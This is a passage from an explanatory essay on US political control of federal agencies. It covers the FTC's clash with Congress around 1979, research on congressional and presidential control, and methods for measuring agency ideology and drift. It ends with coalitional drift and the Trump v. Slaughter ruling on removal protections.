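Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition, and later extended its remit to unfair and deceptive practices towards consumers. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In the 1960s the agency did little, and its jobs served mainly as political favours. In 1969 investigators working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a scathing report on it, and a study by the American Bar Association was also critical. President Nixon then appointed two reforming chairmen in succession. The second, Miles Kirkpatrick, had led the bar association's study.

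Congress also encouraged the FTC to do more. Three Democrats on the Senate's consumer subcommittee, Warren Magnuson, Philip Hart and Frank Moss, held hearings on subjects the FTC later took up. In 1975 the Magnuson-Moss Act confirmed that the FTC could write consumer protection rules for whole industries, and the agency was already drafting several. It also sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, and investigated insurers, used-car dealers, undertakers and opticians. As late as 1977, members of Congress complained that its rulemaking was too slow.

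Michael Pertschuk became chairman that year. As chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, he had written much of the legislation the FTC administered. In 1978 the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Westen (2006), who helped develop the proposals as a senior FTC official, describes them in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. One would have banned all advertising to children too young to understand that an advertisement was trying to sell them something. Another would have banned advertisements to older children for sugary foods that rot teeth. For other sugary products, such as soft drinks, advertisers would have had to include nutritional warnings or pay for opposing messages.

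In a lecture, *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), Pertschuk explained that he had expected most members of Congress to hesitate to side with "junk food" advertisers against children. But the plan made the FTC appear to be taking over the job of parents. The Washington Post, a liberal newspaper, called it "a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny". Industries opposed to the plan raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget, to fight it. Even cigarette companies joined in, because they feared they would be next.

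Pertschuk had also neglected Congress. In March 1979 he appeared before a House subcommittee that controlled the FTC's funding, where Joseph Early of Massachusetts asked what the agency had ever done for the citizens of Worcester. Pertschuk had no good answer. His staff then searched three days of Worcester newspapers and found 15 advertisements that showed some benefit from the FTC's work, such as discounts on Levi's jeans. Pertschuk described them in a long letter to Early. A year later Early praised the agency for being sensitive to unnecessary regulation.

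Most of Congress was harder to win over. In the autumn of 1979 the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings, mostly on complaints about the FTC from companies and trade associations. Senator John Danforth said he heard such complaints at every Kiwanis or Rotary luncheon in Missouri. The House voted two to one to stop a rule that would have made funeral directors give customers itemised prices. By then, according to Pertschuk, any amendment labelled regulatory reform would have passed.

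The FTC's supporters then raised fire alarms too. Labour unions, consumer groups and organisations of older people formed a coalition to defend the agency, and older voters wrote to their representatives about funeral prices. After a sympathetic television report, President Carter promised to veto any bill that would "cripple the FTC". Several further amendments against particular FTC cases were defeated in the Senate or withdrawn by their sponsors, but the Senate kept the limits on the FTC's power over children's advertising.

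Meanwhile, the committees that controlled spending had threatened to withhold the FTC's money until Congress agreed on a bill. The agency's temporary funding ran out at the end of April 1980. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti had just advised that an agency without an appropriation generally could not keep its staff at work, and the FTC became the first to close under his opinion, as Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025) recounts. Eleven investigators examining oil company documents in Texas had to go home, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019). Pertschuk called the one-day closure "basically idiotic".

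The FTC Improvements Act followed in May. It barred the FTC from using unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising, and gave Congress a veto over the agency's future rules. The funeral rule survived and took effect in 1984.

The FTC could still have banned the children's advertisements as deceptive, but it ended the proceeding in 1981 without adopting a rule. President Reagan's new chairman opposed the plan, and Westen admits that the staff had also failed to find a workable rule. They considered banning advertisements on programmes where very young children made up half the audience, but only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, qualified. To cover Saturday morning television, they would have had to lower the threshold to about 19 per cent, which would have affected programmes watched mostly by older children and adults. So Congress probably hastened the end of a proposal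 that might have failed anyway.

### Had the agency changed, or the committee?

Many in Congress described 1979 as the year they finally caught up with a runaway agency, the Federal Trade Commission. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), Weingast and Moran argued that the agency had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted until those overseers changed.

They measured senators' preferences with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 by their votes. The scores alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of senators' votes on FTC matters. That is encouraging, but how much so depends on how one-sided the votes were. If 75 per cent of them had gone the same way, guessing that way every time would have been right 75 per cent of the time without the scores.

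Weingast and Moran then tested whether the scores of the consumer subcommittee and its chairman could explain which laws the FTC chose to enforce from 1964 to 1976. When the scores were higher, a larger share of the FTC's cases came under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer law that liberals favoured, and a smaller share came under older laws, such as those on fur and wool labels and the Robinson-Patman Act, which protected small businesses. They concluded that the FTC was very sensitive to the subcommittee's wishes.

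After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. By their account, the FTC was preparing many rules and couldn't change direction at once, so the new subcommittee used hearings and sanctions to reverse its predecessors' policy.

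Pertschuk's account supports much of this. He recalled that as a committee aide he had made commissioners "bend to the will of Congress as we shaped it". As chairman, he did not fully understand that the committee's liberal majority was gone. He had a reason to portray himself as loyal to an earlier Congress, but he was also admitting a serious mistake in his own area of expertise.

However, the change in membership explains less than it first appears to, because the mood of Congress had also changed. In 1977, after most of the old members had left, the subcommittee's score was still 11 points above the Senate's. The large fall came over the next two years. John Durkin, one of the two members who stayed, described the 1979 hearings as "shock therapy for bureaucrats". Two members who arrived in 1977, Magnuson and Bob Packwood, sponsored an amendment to save the children's advertising proceeding.

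The caseload results are also weaker than they look. They cover only 13 years, all before the confrontation. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, so the share of cases under it had to start at zero and rise, regardless of the subcommittee's views. If the subcommittee became more liberal over the same years, its liberalism and the share of these cases would rise together even if it had no influence on the agency. According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, the original statistical model had serious problems, and Randall Calvert joined Weingast and Moran to redo the analysis in 1986.

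Even if Weingast and Moran were right that the FTC obeyed its Senate subcommittee, the agency could still have drifted. For most of the decade to 1976 the subcommittee was well to the left of the Senate as a whole, so obeying it might have taken the FTC further than the coalition that passed the laws intended. Weingast and Moran themselves thought the real problem was that committees were unrepresentative, and that reforms tying agencies more closely to committees would make it worse.

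### Moe's objections

In *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), the political scientist Terry Moe criticised both the theory and the evidence for it. He accepted that treating Congress as a principal and an agency as its agent was useful. But according to Wikisum's *Moe*, he objected that the theory showed only how Congress might control an agency, not that it would. Members care about re-election, and few voters notice when an agency drifts, so members will often have better uses for their time.

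Moe also thought the punishments were weaker than the theory assumed. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too little will make it enforce the law even less. New legislation is hard to pass, as the spatial model also implies. Presidents choose the heads of agencies, and the Senate usually accepts their choices.

The FTC's experience supports part of this. Congress did punish the agency, by threatening its funding and passing a law against it. But this took many months of lobbying by some of the best-connected lobbyists in the country, and the president weakened the punishment by threatening a veto. A more popular agency could probably have got away with more.

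The FTC also had several principals, and the studies by Weingast and his colleagues gave Nixon too little credit for its revival. His chairmen dismissed the patronage staff and made the agency active, while some members of Congress resisted because they wanted to keep the jobs. One would expect an active FTC whether a liberal subcommittee or Nixon's chairmen controlled it, so a statistical test that includes the subcommittee but leaves out the president can't distinguish between the two explanations.

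Timothy Muris, a former FTC official, also disputed the extent of congressional control in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and Weingast and Moran replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). Weingast had already softened the claim in *The congressional-bureaucratic system* (1984), where he wrote that he had argued "an extreme view" mainly to show that the opposite extreme, in which agencies dominate, did not fit the evidence. He raised the possibility of a more moderate "shared-influence" theory, which is much easier to defend and largely unaffected by Moe's objections.

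### Tests on more agencies

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked what seven agencies produced over time, such as inspections and enforcement actions, rather than counting hearings. They looked for changes in this output after specific political events in the late Carter and early Reagan years. If an agency's output has followed a steady pattern and then shifts just after a new head arrives, the new head is a plausible cause.

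All seven agencies that Wood and Waterman studied responded to politicians. Appointments mattered most, while budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations mattered less. In five of the seven, output shifted immediately after a change of leadership. Wood and Waterman call appointment a power that the president and Congress share, but if Moe is right that the Senate usually defers to the president, their findings are mostly evidence of presidential influence. The importance of appointments also explains why it matters so much whether a president can dismiss commissioners at will, the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

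The method cannot easily separate the effects of events that happen close together, and Reagan's appointees, his budget cuts and a new Republican majority in the Senate all arrived in 1981. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, and the White House budget director cut the budget by 21 per cent and staff by 26 per cent in Reagan's first two years, according to *EPA Under Siege* (2023), a paper from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group critical of such cuts. Over the same period, the number of civil cases that regional offices referred to headquarters fell by 79 per cent. Staff cuts of that size would not normally reduce cases by so much, so Gorsuch's leadership and her reorganisation of the enforcement office probably mattered more than the lost money.

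Wikisum's *Wood*, which summarises a 1988 study of the EPA's clean air enforcement, reports that Reagan's efforts reduced regulation for a while. Revelations of conflicts of interest and of lying under oath ended the campaign after two years. Wood concluded that scholars who stressed agencies' independence and those who stressed politicians' control were both partly right.

Active oversight by Congress had meanwhile become much more common. In *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990), Joel Aberbach counted the days that committees, excluding a few such as Appropriations, spent on hearings and meetings mainly about oversight. The total rose from 146 in the first half of 1961 to 587 in the first half of 1983, or from about 8 to 25 per cent of all committee meeting days. Members had larger staffs by then, and after Watergate they had more reason to distrust the executive. The old complaint that Congress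 neglected oversight was out of date, and so was the suggestion that committees mostly wait for others to raise the alarm. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise found that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies.

More hearings don't necessarily mean more control, however. Congress can need fewer hearings when its threats are working, so frequent hearings may be a sign that the threats are failing. Evidence about what agencies do after a hearing is more useful. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein found that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies' behaviour.

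*Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* reports that by the 1990s Wood and Waterman regarded it as established that elected politicians can control agencies, and wanted researchers to study what helps or limits that control. Their general claim that agencies respond is well supported. Agencies respond most clearly to new leaders, and to a lesser degree to budgets and pressure from Congress. But none of these studies supports the stronger claim that Congress by itself, let alone one subcommittee, decides what agencies do.

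### Why most officials work without close supervision

Politicians and agency heads can watch only a little of what officials do. A manager who spends 20 hours a week observing ten subordinates sees each for two hours, or 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. If officials worked only under threat, little work would get done.

In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates studied how officials behave on the job, using surveys of federal employees and social workers and records from observers who accompanied police officers on patrol. In their account, an official can work, shirk, or commit sabotage, which means deliberately working against a policy. They found that most officials worked hard most of the time, and that supervisors had surprisingly little effect on this. Officials worked because they believed in what they were doing, and they learned from colleagues how to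 behave. Brehm and Gates concluded that an agency's choice of recruits matters more than its supervision of them. Kaufman's findings about forest rangers were similar. However, people who describe their own effort in a survey have an obvious reason to overstate it.

Willing officials may still disagree with the person in charge. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, imagines a career official who has spent years enforcing pollution laws at the EPA and then gets a president and an agency head who care more about reducing the burden on industry. She studied four agencies under Reagan and found that career staff mostly cooperated with his appointees, even when they disliked the new policies. Many considered it part of their job to carry out an elected president's wishes.

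This helps to explain why appointments have such quick effects. But the Forest Service's dispute over the spotted owl suggested that obeying superiors can also lead an agency to depart from the law. Under Reagan, the EPA's case referrals collapsed even though Congress had not rewritten the main pollution statutes.

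## How can an agency's drift be measured?

Measuring bureaucratic drift requires placing three positions on the same scale: what the enacting coalition intended, what the agency wants, and what the agency does. In the earlier pollution example, the law set policy at 50. The agency wanted 65 but chose 55 because a committee would have held hearings over anything higher. The agency drifted by 5 points, but a researcher who knew only what it wanted would have estimated 15, three times the actual amount.

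Most studies measure only what agencies want, usually as a position between liberal and conservative. Researchers can't infer this from an agency's decisions alone. Richardson, Clinton and Lewis (2017), in *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill*, point out that a policy proposal is partly a reaction to the incentives the agency faces, so it may differ from what the agency wants. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in agencies' reputations and in officials' opinions, donations and party registration.

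### Ratings by outside experts

Some scholars have labelled agencies by the party in power when Congress created them. *Separated Powers in the United States* (Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues, 2012) shows that this method can badly misplace agencies. It ranks the Council of Economic Advisers as more liberal than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency when the Council began, while the parties shared control when the EPA did. Scholars do not see the two agencies that way. Other researchers have used the current president's party, which gives every agency the same position at any one time.

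Clinton and Lewis (2007), in *Expert Opinion, Agency Characteristics, and Agency Preferences*, asked people who study agencies instead. According to their *Codebook for the Clinton-Lewis PA data* (2018), they sent a list of 82 agencies to 37 experts in 2006, 30 of them political scientists. The 23 who replied marked whether each agency's policy views slanted liberal, slanted conservative or did neither consistently, or answered "don't know". Clinton and Lewis then used a statistical model to combine these answers with facts about each agency.

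Few people know much about an obscure body such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and some may rate it conservative because its name contains the word "defense". If most raters guess the same way, their ratings will agree even if they are wrong. There are also no comparable scores for politicians, so an agency rated as liberal might still be to the right of the Senate.

### Putting officials and senators on one line

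Clinton and colleagues made the views of officials and legislators comparable by asking both the same questions. In 2007–08 they sent a survey to 7,448 senior officials, both career staff and political appointees, and a third replied. They asked the officials how they would have voted on 14 measures that had come before the House or Senate in 2006, such as an increase in the minimum wage.

For example, suppose four senators' voting records put them at 10, 30, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0, the most liberal, to 100, the most conservative. All but the senator at 80 vote for bill A, so the line between supporters and opponents falls at about 70. Only the senators at 10 and 30 vote for bill B, so its line is at about 45. Only the senator at 10 votes for bill C, so its line is at about 20. An official who says she would have voted for A and B but against C therefore belongs between 20 and 45, close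 to the senator at 30. If the survey had only asked her to describe her politics, she might have said "moderate", and so might the senator at 60.

The actual model estimates everyone's position at once and allows for votes that don't fit the pattern. It uses four bills that both chambers voted on to place the House and Senate on the same scale. The table gives each group's median position, and higher numbers are more conservative.

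| Group, 2005–06 | Median position |
|---|---|
| House Democrats | −1.02 |
| Senate Democrats | −0.71 |
| Career executives | −0.05 |
| Whole Senate | 0.22 |
| Appointed executives | 0.30 |
| Whole House | 0.34 |
| Senate Republicans | 0.73 |
| President George W. Bush | 0.85 |
| House Republicans | 0.86 |

Career officials were to the left of the median member of each chamber of Congress, but much closer to those medians than the typical congressional Democrat was. Staff at the National Labor Relations Board, the EPA and the health department were among the most liberal, while those in the armed services, the Defense Department and Homeland Security were the most conservative.

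Democrats made up 59 per cent of those who replied, which could have meant that Democrats unhappy with Bush were more likely to reply. The researchers checked this against voter registration records in Washington and Maryland. Of the executives they could trace there, 57.4 per cent were registered Democrats, and they found no sign that either party had been more likely to reply. They couldn't run the same check in Virginia, where more than half of the executives with known addresses lived, because voters there don't register by party.

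Officials also answer confidentially and face no consequences for their answers, whereas senators vote under pressure from party leaders and voters. If that pressure pushes senators towards the extremes, officials will look more moderate than they would if they were voting in the Senate.

The questions avoided the agencies' own work, because officials might have answered questions about it strategically. This was sensible, but it means an EPA official's score reflects her views on matters like the minimum wage, not air pollution. Someone can be conservative on most subjects and still want strict limits on soot. The surveys of forest rangers, which asked about timber and grazing, covered fewer people but came closer to the decisions rangers make.

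### Whose views are the agency's?

Even with a perfect survey of officials, researchers must decide how to combine their views into one position for the agency. The median member's position is a reasonable summary of a legislature that decides by majority vote, but officials don't vote on what their agency will do. Clinton and colleagues tried both averaging all the replies from an agency and weighting appointees and career staff by how much influence respondents thought each group had over policy. On average, appointees received 56 per cent of the weight.

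The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Suppose 90 career officials average −0.4 and ten appointees average 0.6. The simple average is −0.3, which is 0.52 to the left of the Senate's median of 0.22. If appointees get 56 per cent of the weight, the agency's position becomes 0.16 and the gap shrinks to 0.06. In the real data, the two sets of agency scores had a correlation of about 0.7.

Clinton and colleagues used their scores to test Gailmard and Patty's model, in which a legislature may give more freedom to an agency with somewhat different views to encourage its staff to become experts. They treated short laws as a sign of discretion. As predicted, laws were shorter for agencies at a moderate distance from the House median than for those very near or very far from it. They report that laws were about 3.5 per cent shorter at the average distance than at no distance. But their equation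 predicts the logarithm of the word count, and a fall of 3.5 in a natural logarithm means a law about 97 per cent shorter. An effect that large is hard to believe, even if its direction is right. The test also concerns how much freedom Congress gives agencies, not how they use it.

### Ratings by officials themselves

Richardson and colleagues returned to ratings but collected them from insiders, more than 1,500 federal executives who rated agencies from 1 for liberal to 5 for conservative in a 2014 survey. The researchers asked about leanings that last through both Democratic and Republican administrations. Everyone rated the same two central offices, which helped adjust for differences in how people used the scale. The researchers also gave more weight to ratings from people who had worked with the agency.

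The results cover 165 agencies, including many inside larger departments. In the State Department, executives saw the bureau that protects diplomats as quite conservative and the one concerned with democracy and human rights as much more liberal, a difference that a single score for the department would hide. A separate question asked about the skill of agencies' staff, and the ratings were only weakly related to ideology. A politician may therefore have to choose between a skilled agency and one that shares his views, as in the models where the ally principle fails.

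The insiders' ratings correlated at 0.88 with the outside experts' ratings and at 0.75 with career executives' descriptions of their own politics. This is some evidence that the ratings are accurate, but insiders and outsiders may both be relying on the same agency reputations. Richardson and colleagues accept that they can't show the ratings are accurate, and recommend them mainly as a measure of what political elites believe about agencies. Those beliefs matter even if they are wrong, because they affect how legislators treat an agency they think is liberal.

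Ratings from 2014 may be out of date because many officials have left the civil service since January 2025. Experts surveyed now would know which agencies the administration cut most deeply and might rate them accordingly. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) argues for using language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, when a shock disrupts the usual methods. A model's ratings would be cheap and easy to repeat. But its training text probably includes press descriptions of agencies and perhaps the older ratings themselves, so agreement with those ratings would be weak evidence that either is right.

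### Donations and party registration

Researchers can learn something about officials' views from their political donations, without a survey. In *Federal Employee Unionization and Presidential Control of the Bureaucracy* (2015), Jowei Chen and Tim Johnson used employees' donations to estimate the positions of 76 agencies. With Adam Bonica, they studied the ideology of political appointees and the Senate's role in selecting them.

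Donations are real behaviour, and researchers can follow them from one administration to the next. But most people never give to a campaign, and those who do probably care more about politics than their colleagues. Richardson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between their ratings and Chen and Johnson's scores for the Obama years, so either measure accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

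Party registration covers many more people. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registration data. Political appointees came and went with the president's party, but the civil service showed no such cycle. Democrats were the largest group of civil servants, and Spenkuch and colleagues found that their share rose with seniority, mostly because of measurable differences between employees.

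Career staff stay when the presidency changes hands, so the same official may work under a president of her own party and then under one from the other. Spenkuch and colleagues used this to study procurement officers, who manage government contracts. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer's party differed from the president's. Lasting differences in ability between Democratic and Republican officers can't explain this result, because the researchers compared each officer's own contracts under presidents of different parties.

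In the working-paper version, Spenkuch and colleagues estimated the extra overrun at 8 per cent of the average overrun. If contracts normally ran $100,000 over budget, a mismatched officer's contracts would run about $108,000 over. The comparison could mislead if new administrations gave harder contracts to officers from the other party.

The study found signs of a "morale effect", in which mismatched officials are less motivated to pursue the organisation's mission. If that is the right explanation, the study measured slack rather than drift, because a Democratic officer who manages an aircraft contract less carefully under a Republican president isn't moving defence policy to the left. Party registration is also a crude measure of what officials want, because it puts moderate and radical Democrats in the same group.

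### Why liberal staff do not mean a drifting agency

All these methods can show that an agency's staff lean one way, but the law they carry out may lean the same way. Federal executives rate the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces civil rights laws in the workplace, as one of the most liberal agencies. The agency hasn't drifted if its liberal staff enforce those laws as Congress intended, but it would drift if conservative staff declined to enforce them.

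The coalition that passed a law may also differ greatly from the politicians now in office. The common scale compares officials with the Congress of 2005–06, but the EPA was then enforcing a 1970 clean air law, with later amendments. An official to the left of the 2005 Senate might have been close to the senators who voted for the original law. To measure drift, researchers would need the enacting coalition's position on the law's subject, not a later Senate's position on politics in general.

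Officials may also set their own views aside, as most of the career staff in Golden's study did under Reagan. Studies of the Federal Trade Commission's caseload and Wood and Waterman's work on seven agencies measured what agencies did, which is closer to drift than what their staff believed. But a change in output after an election shows only that an agency responded to politicians, not whether it moved towards the law or away from it.

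### Estimating positions from agencies' rules

Acs (2025), in *Mapping the Political Contours of the Regulatory State*, estimated agencies' positions from how the White House treats their planned rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews draft regulations for the president and can delay, change or block them. Agencies list their planned rules in advance and say which ones they consider significant. OIRA is supposed to review significant rules, but it can skip some and review others that the agency called minor.

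The method assumes that OIRA reviews an agency's rules more often the more the agency disagrees with the president. If OIRA never reviewed an agency's rules, the agency would write whatever it wanted. If OIRA reviewed all of them, the agency would write acceptable rules and the reviews would waste time. Each side therefore does best to be somewhat unpredictable.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that an agency loses 3 points when OIRA catches and rejects a rule. If the agency would gain 1 point by getting its preferred rule through, it has no reason to try when OIRA reviews a quarter of its rules, because the 75 per cent chance of gaining 1 point is offset by the 25 per cent chance of losing 3. If the agency disagreed more strongly and would gain 3 points, OIRA would have to review half of its rules to deter it.

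Acs compared how often OIRA reviewed each agency's rules under Democratic and Republican presidents, allowing for how many rules the agency had called significant. If OIRA reviews 60 per cent of an agency's rules under Republicans and 40 per cent under Democrats, the model places that agency on the liberal side. If OIRA reviews 60 per cent under both, the model places the agency near the middle, since neither party seems to distrust it more. The presidents' positions come from the stands they took on votes in Congress, so the model can place agencies on the same scale as legislators.

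The estimates cover 69 agencies from Clinton's presidency through Trump's first term. They place the workplace safety agency to the left of the most liberal senator and rank the Small Business Administration as the most conservative agency. When averaged by department, the results broadly agree with earlier work. Acs compared five studies, all of which put the EPA and the labour and health departments in the more liberal half, and Defense and Homeland Security in the more conservative half.

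The agreement is much weaker for individual agencies. The correlation was only 0.11 across the 61 agencies that Acs could match to the ratings by federal executives, and 0.42 without four outliers. One outlier was the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its staff and reputation are fairly conservative, but it provides government health care, and Republican White Houses have reviewed its rules more closely than Democratic White Houses have. Congress gave the department that task, so a conservative employee who does it well is following the law, whatever he thinks of government health care.

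The method misses policy that agencies make without formal rules. Other studies find the Education Department's staff very liberal, but this method rates the department as moderate. Acs suggests this is partly because the department often put controversial policies into guidance to schools and colleges rather than into rules.

A more serious limitation for studying drift is that the scores measure an agency's distance from the president, not from the law. On this scale, the EPA's air office moved sharply towards Trump's position during his first term, when EPA head Scott Pruitt was rolling back climate rules and OIRA had less reason to check the office's work. The same change may have taken the office further from what the coalition that passed the Clean Air Act intended, but the scores can't show this because that coalition isn't on the scale.

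Acs also found that agencies published more pages of final rules when they were closer to the president. A typical shift away from the president was associated with roughly 5 to 20 per cent fewer pages a year. He warns that the link may not be causal, since OIRA's reviews might themselves shorten rules, but the pattern remained when he excluded rules that OIRA had reviewed at the proposal stage. More pages aren't evidence of drift, because Congress may have ordered the rules.

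### Comparing actions with the law

The older, less statistical work sometimes comes closer to measuring drift. GAO's auditors in California and Balla, in his study of Medicare fees, could compare what an agency did with a fairly definite intent in the law. They knew much less about what officials wanted, so they had more trouble showing why policy had departed from the law.

A fuller study would take a law with a definite standard, ask the officials in charge what standard they would choose, and record the one they enforce. In the pollution example, those three standards would be 50, 65 and 55. But this method would work only for laws that set a definite standard, and those laws probably leave agencies less room to drift.

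## Whose intent does an agency depart from when the majority changes?

Policy can move away from a law's original purpose even when the agency does what elected politicians tell it, because the coalition that passed the law may lose power to one that wants something else. This is called coalitional drift. A legislature that protects a law against coalitional drift may make bureaucratic drift worse.

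### Protecting a law from the next majority

In a 1989 commentary on McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described the trade-off facing a coalition that passes an agency's law. Shepsle returned to it in 1992. The coalition can make the agency easy to control, for instance by letting the president dismiss its head at any time, and use that power to keep the agency close to the law. But if its rivals win the next election, they inherit the power and can pull the agency away from the law without passing a new one. The coalition can instead insulate the agency with fixed terms for its leaders and limits on dismissal, which reduces both its rivals' influence over the agency and its own.

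In the pollution example, the law sets policy at 50. Suppose the coalition's loss is the square of the distance between 50 and the policy the agency delivers. An insulated agency follows its own officials' views and delivers 60 whoever is in power, a loss of 100. A responsive agency delivers 50 while the coalition holds power, a loss of 0, and 80 once its rivals do, a loss of 900. If the coalition's chance of losing power is *p*, its average loss with the responsive agency is 900*p*. That is more than 100 when *p* exceeds one in nine, and the coalition should then insulate the agency.

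Few coalitions can be so sure of staying in power. If each side governs half the time, the average loss with a responsive agency is 450. The coalition would then do better with an insulated agency, even one that strayed 21 points from the law.

A coalition gains less from insulating an agency when the parties are closer together. If the rivals wanted 65 instead of 80, the loss under them would be 225, and the coalition should insulate the agency only if its chance of losing power exceeded four in nine. The threshold also depends on how much the coalition dislikes large departures. If it considered a 30-point departure only three times as bad as a 10-point one, the threshold in the original example would rise from one in nine to one in three.

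Insulating an agency helps the coalition that passed the law mainly when its rivals have won only part of the government, such as the presidency, and need the agency's cooperation to change policy. Insulation can't stop rivals who control both chambers and the presidency from repealing the law.

### Can better design limit both kinds of drift?

The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that Congress could limit both kinds of drift through how it first structures an agency, such as whether the agency regulates one industry or several. An agency that regulates only futures trading, for example, gets much of its information from the futures exchanges, and its staff may later want jobs there. It will probably keep serving the exchanges whichever party controls Congress, which suits a coalition that passed the law to help the exchanges.

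This works much less well for a clean air law, whose beneficiaries are numerous and poorly organised. An agency that dealt with only one polluting industry would probably come to sympathise with it.

Legislators may also want things other than a faithful agency. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, lists taking credit, avoiding blame and bringing benefits to constituents among their possible aims. Some of the people who help design an agency may not want it to succeed.

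Terry Moe concluded in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." According to Wikisum, he argued that the interest groups behind a new agency fear losing power, so they ask for rigid rules, professional staff and few political appointees, even where these make the agency clumsier. Their opponents usually have enough votes to demand a compromise, and ask for rights to appeal and present evidence, which let them delay the agency, and for structures that let politicians interfere with it. Presidents later add controls of their own.

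One of Moe's examples was workplace safety regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave rulemaking and inspections to the Labor Department, research to an institute in the health department, and employers' appeals to an independent commission. He attributed this fragmentation to business groups, while labour unions secured provisions to force the agency to act.

If Moe is right, slow enforcement of such a law may not be drift, because part of the coalition that passed it wanted enforcement to be slow. But his main evidence comes from three agencies of the early 1970s. Procedures such as a right of appeal can also correct mistakes as well as obstruct, so opponents' support for a procedure doesn't prove that it makes the agency worse.

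The political scientist David Lewis studied many more agencies, which the US government created between 1946 and 1997, in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003). He found that Congress was more likely to insulate new agencies when its majority disagreed with the president, as the trade-off predicts. Agencies that presidents created themselves were less insulated. Insulated agencies also tended to last longer.

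Insulation may not be why these agencies survived, since a coalition strong enough to insulate an agency may also be strong enough to defend it later. Survival also doesn't show that an agency kept to its original purpose. Still, agencies do risk being abolished. Lewis's earlier work found that about 62 per cent of the agencies created in those years were gone by 1997, and Gersen cites that work against the common belief that agencies last forever.

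### Presidents who depart from the law

The enacting coalition includes the president who signed the law but not his successors. In 1998, under President Clinton, the Environmental Protection Agency's general counsel concluded that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. In 2003, under President George W. Bush, the agency said the Act gave it no authority to regulate them, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it did. The change of president seems at least as good an explanation for the 2003 reversal as Gersen's suggestion that agencies may disclaim such powers to protect their autonomy.

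Congress tried to limit presidents' influence over some agencies by putting commissions in charge of them. The law gives the Federal Trade Commission five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. It also let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

President Franklin Roosevelt tested that limit in 1933 by dismissing William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner whom President Hoover had appointed. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so the president did not need full control of it. Congress later created many more commissions of this kind.

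### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling because *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had settled the question. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the result in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

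Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can be responsible for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. In his account, the First Congress accepted the president's power to dismiss officials when it created the first departments in 1789. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the justices let President Wilson dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The FTC now makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under about 80 laws. Roberts considered all of this executive work.

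Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it created independent agencies. Roberts replied that this was "precisely the problem". He argued that protecting an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it rather than remove politics from it. He added that Congress can't gain a right to another branch's power by using it for a long time. In support, he cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who voted against him. Weingast and Moran's claim that the FTC followed its Senate subcommittee would also support him, though their evidence was weak.

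Roberts thought Congress's reliance mattered only to the narrower question of whether an agency should survive when a court strikes down its commissioners' protection from removal. In earlier cases, the justices had struck down the invalid protection and left the rest of the law in place. He also argued that the public relies on knowing whom to blame when officials use their power badly.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the Constitution doesn't mention dismissal and that Congress and presidents had long settled such matters between them. They had weighed accountability to the president along with expertise, stability and impartiality. She added that presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC, since they choose its chair and help set its budget, and that its priorities had shifted with each recent administration.

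The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as "on precarious legal footing". The Supreme Court left open whether the ruling extends to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors.

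### Career staff

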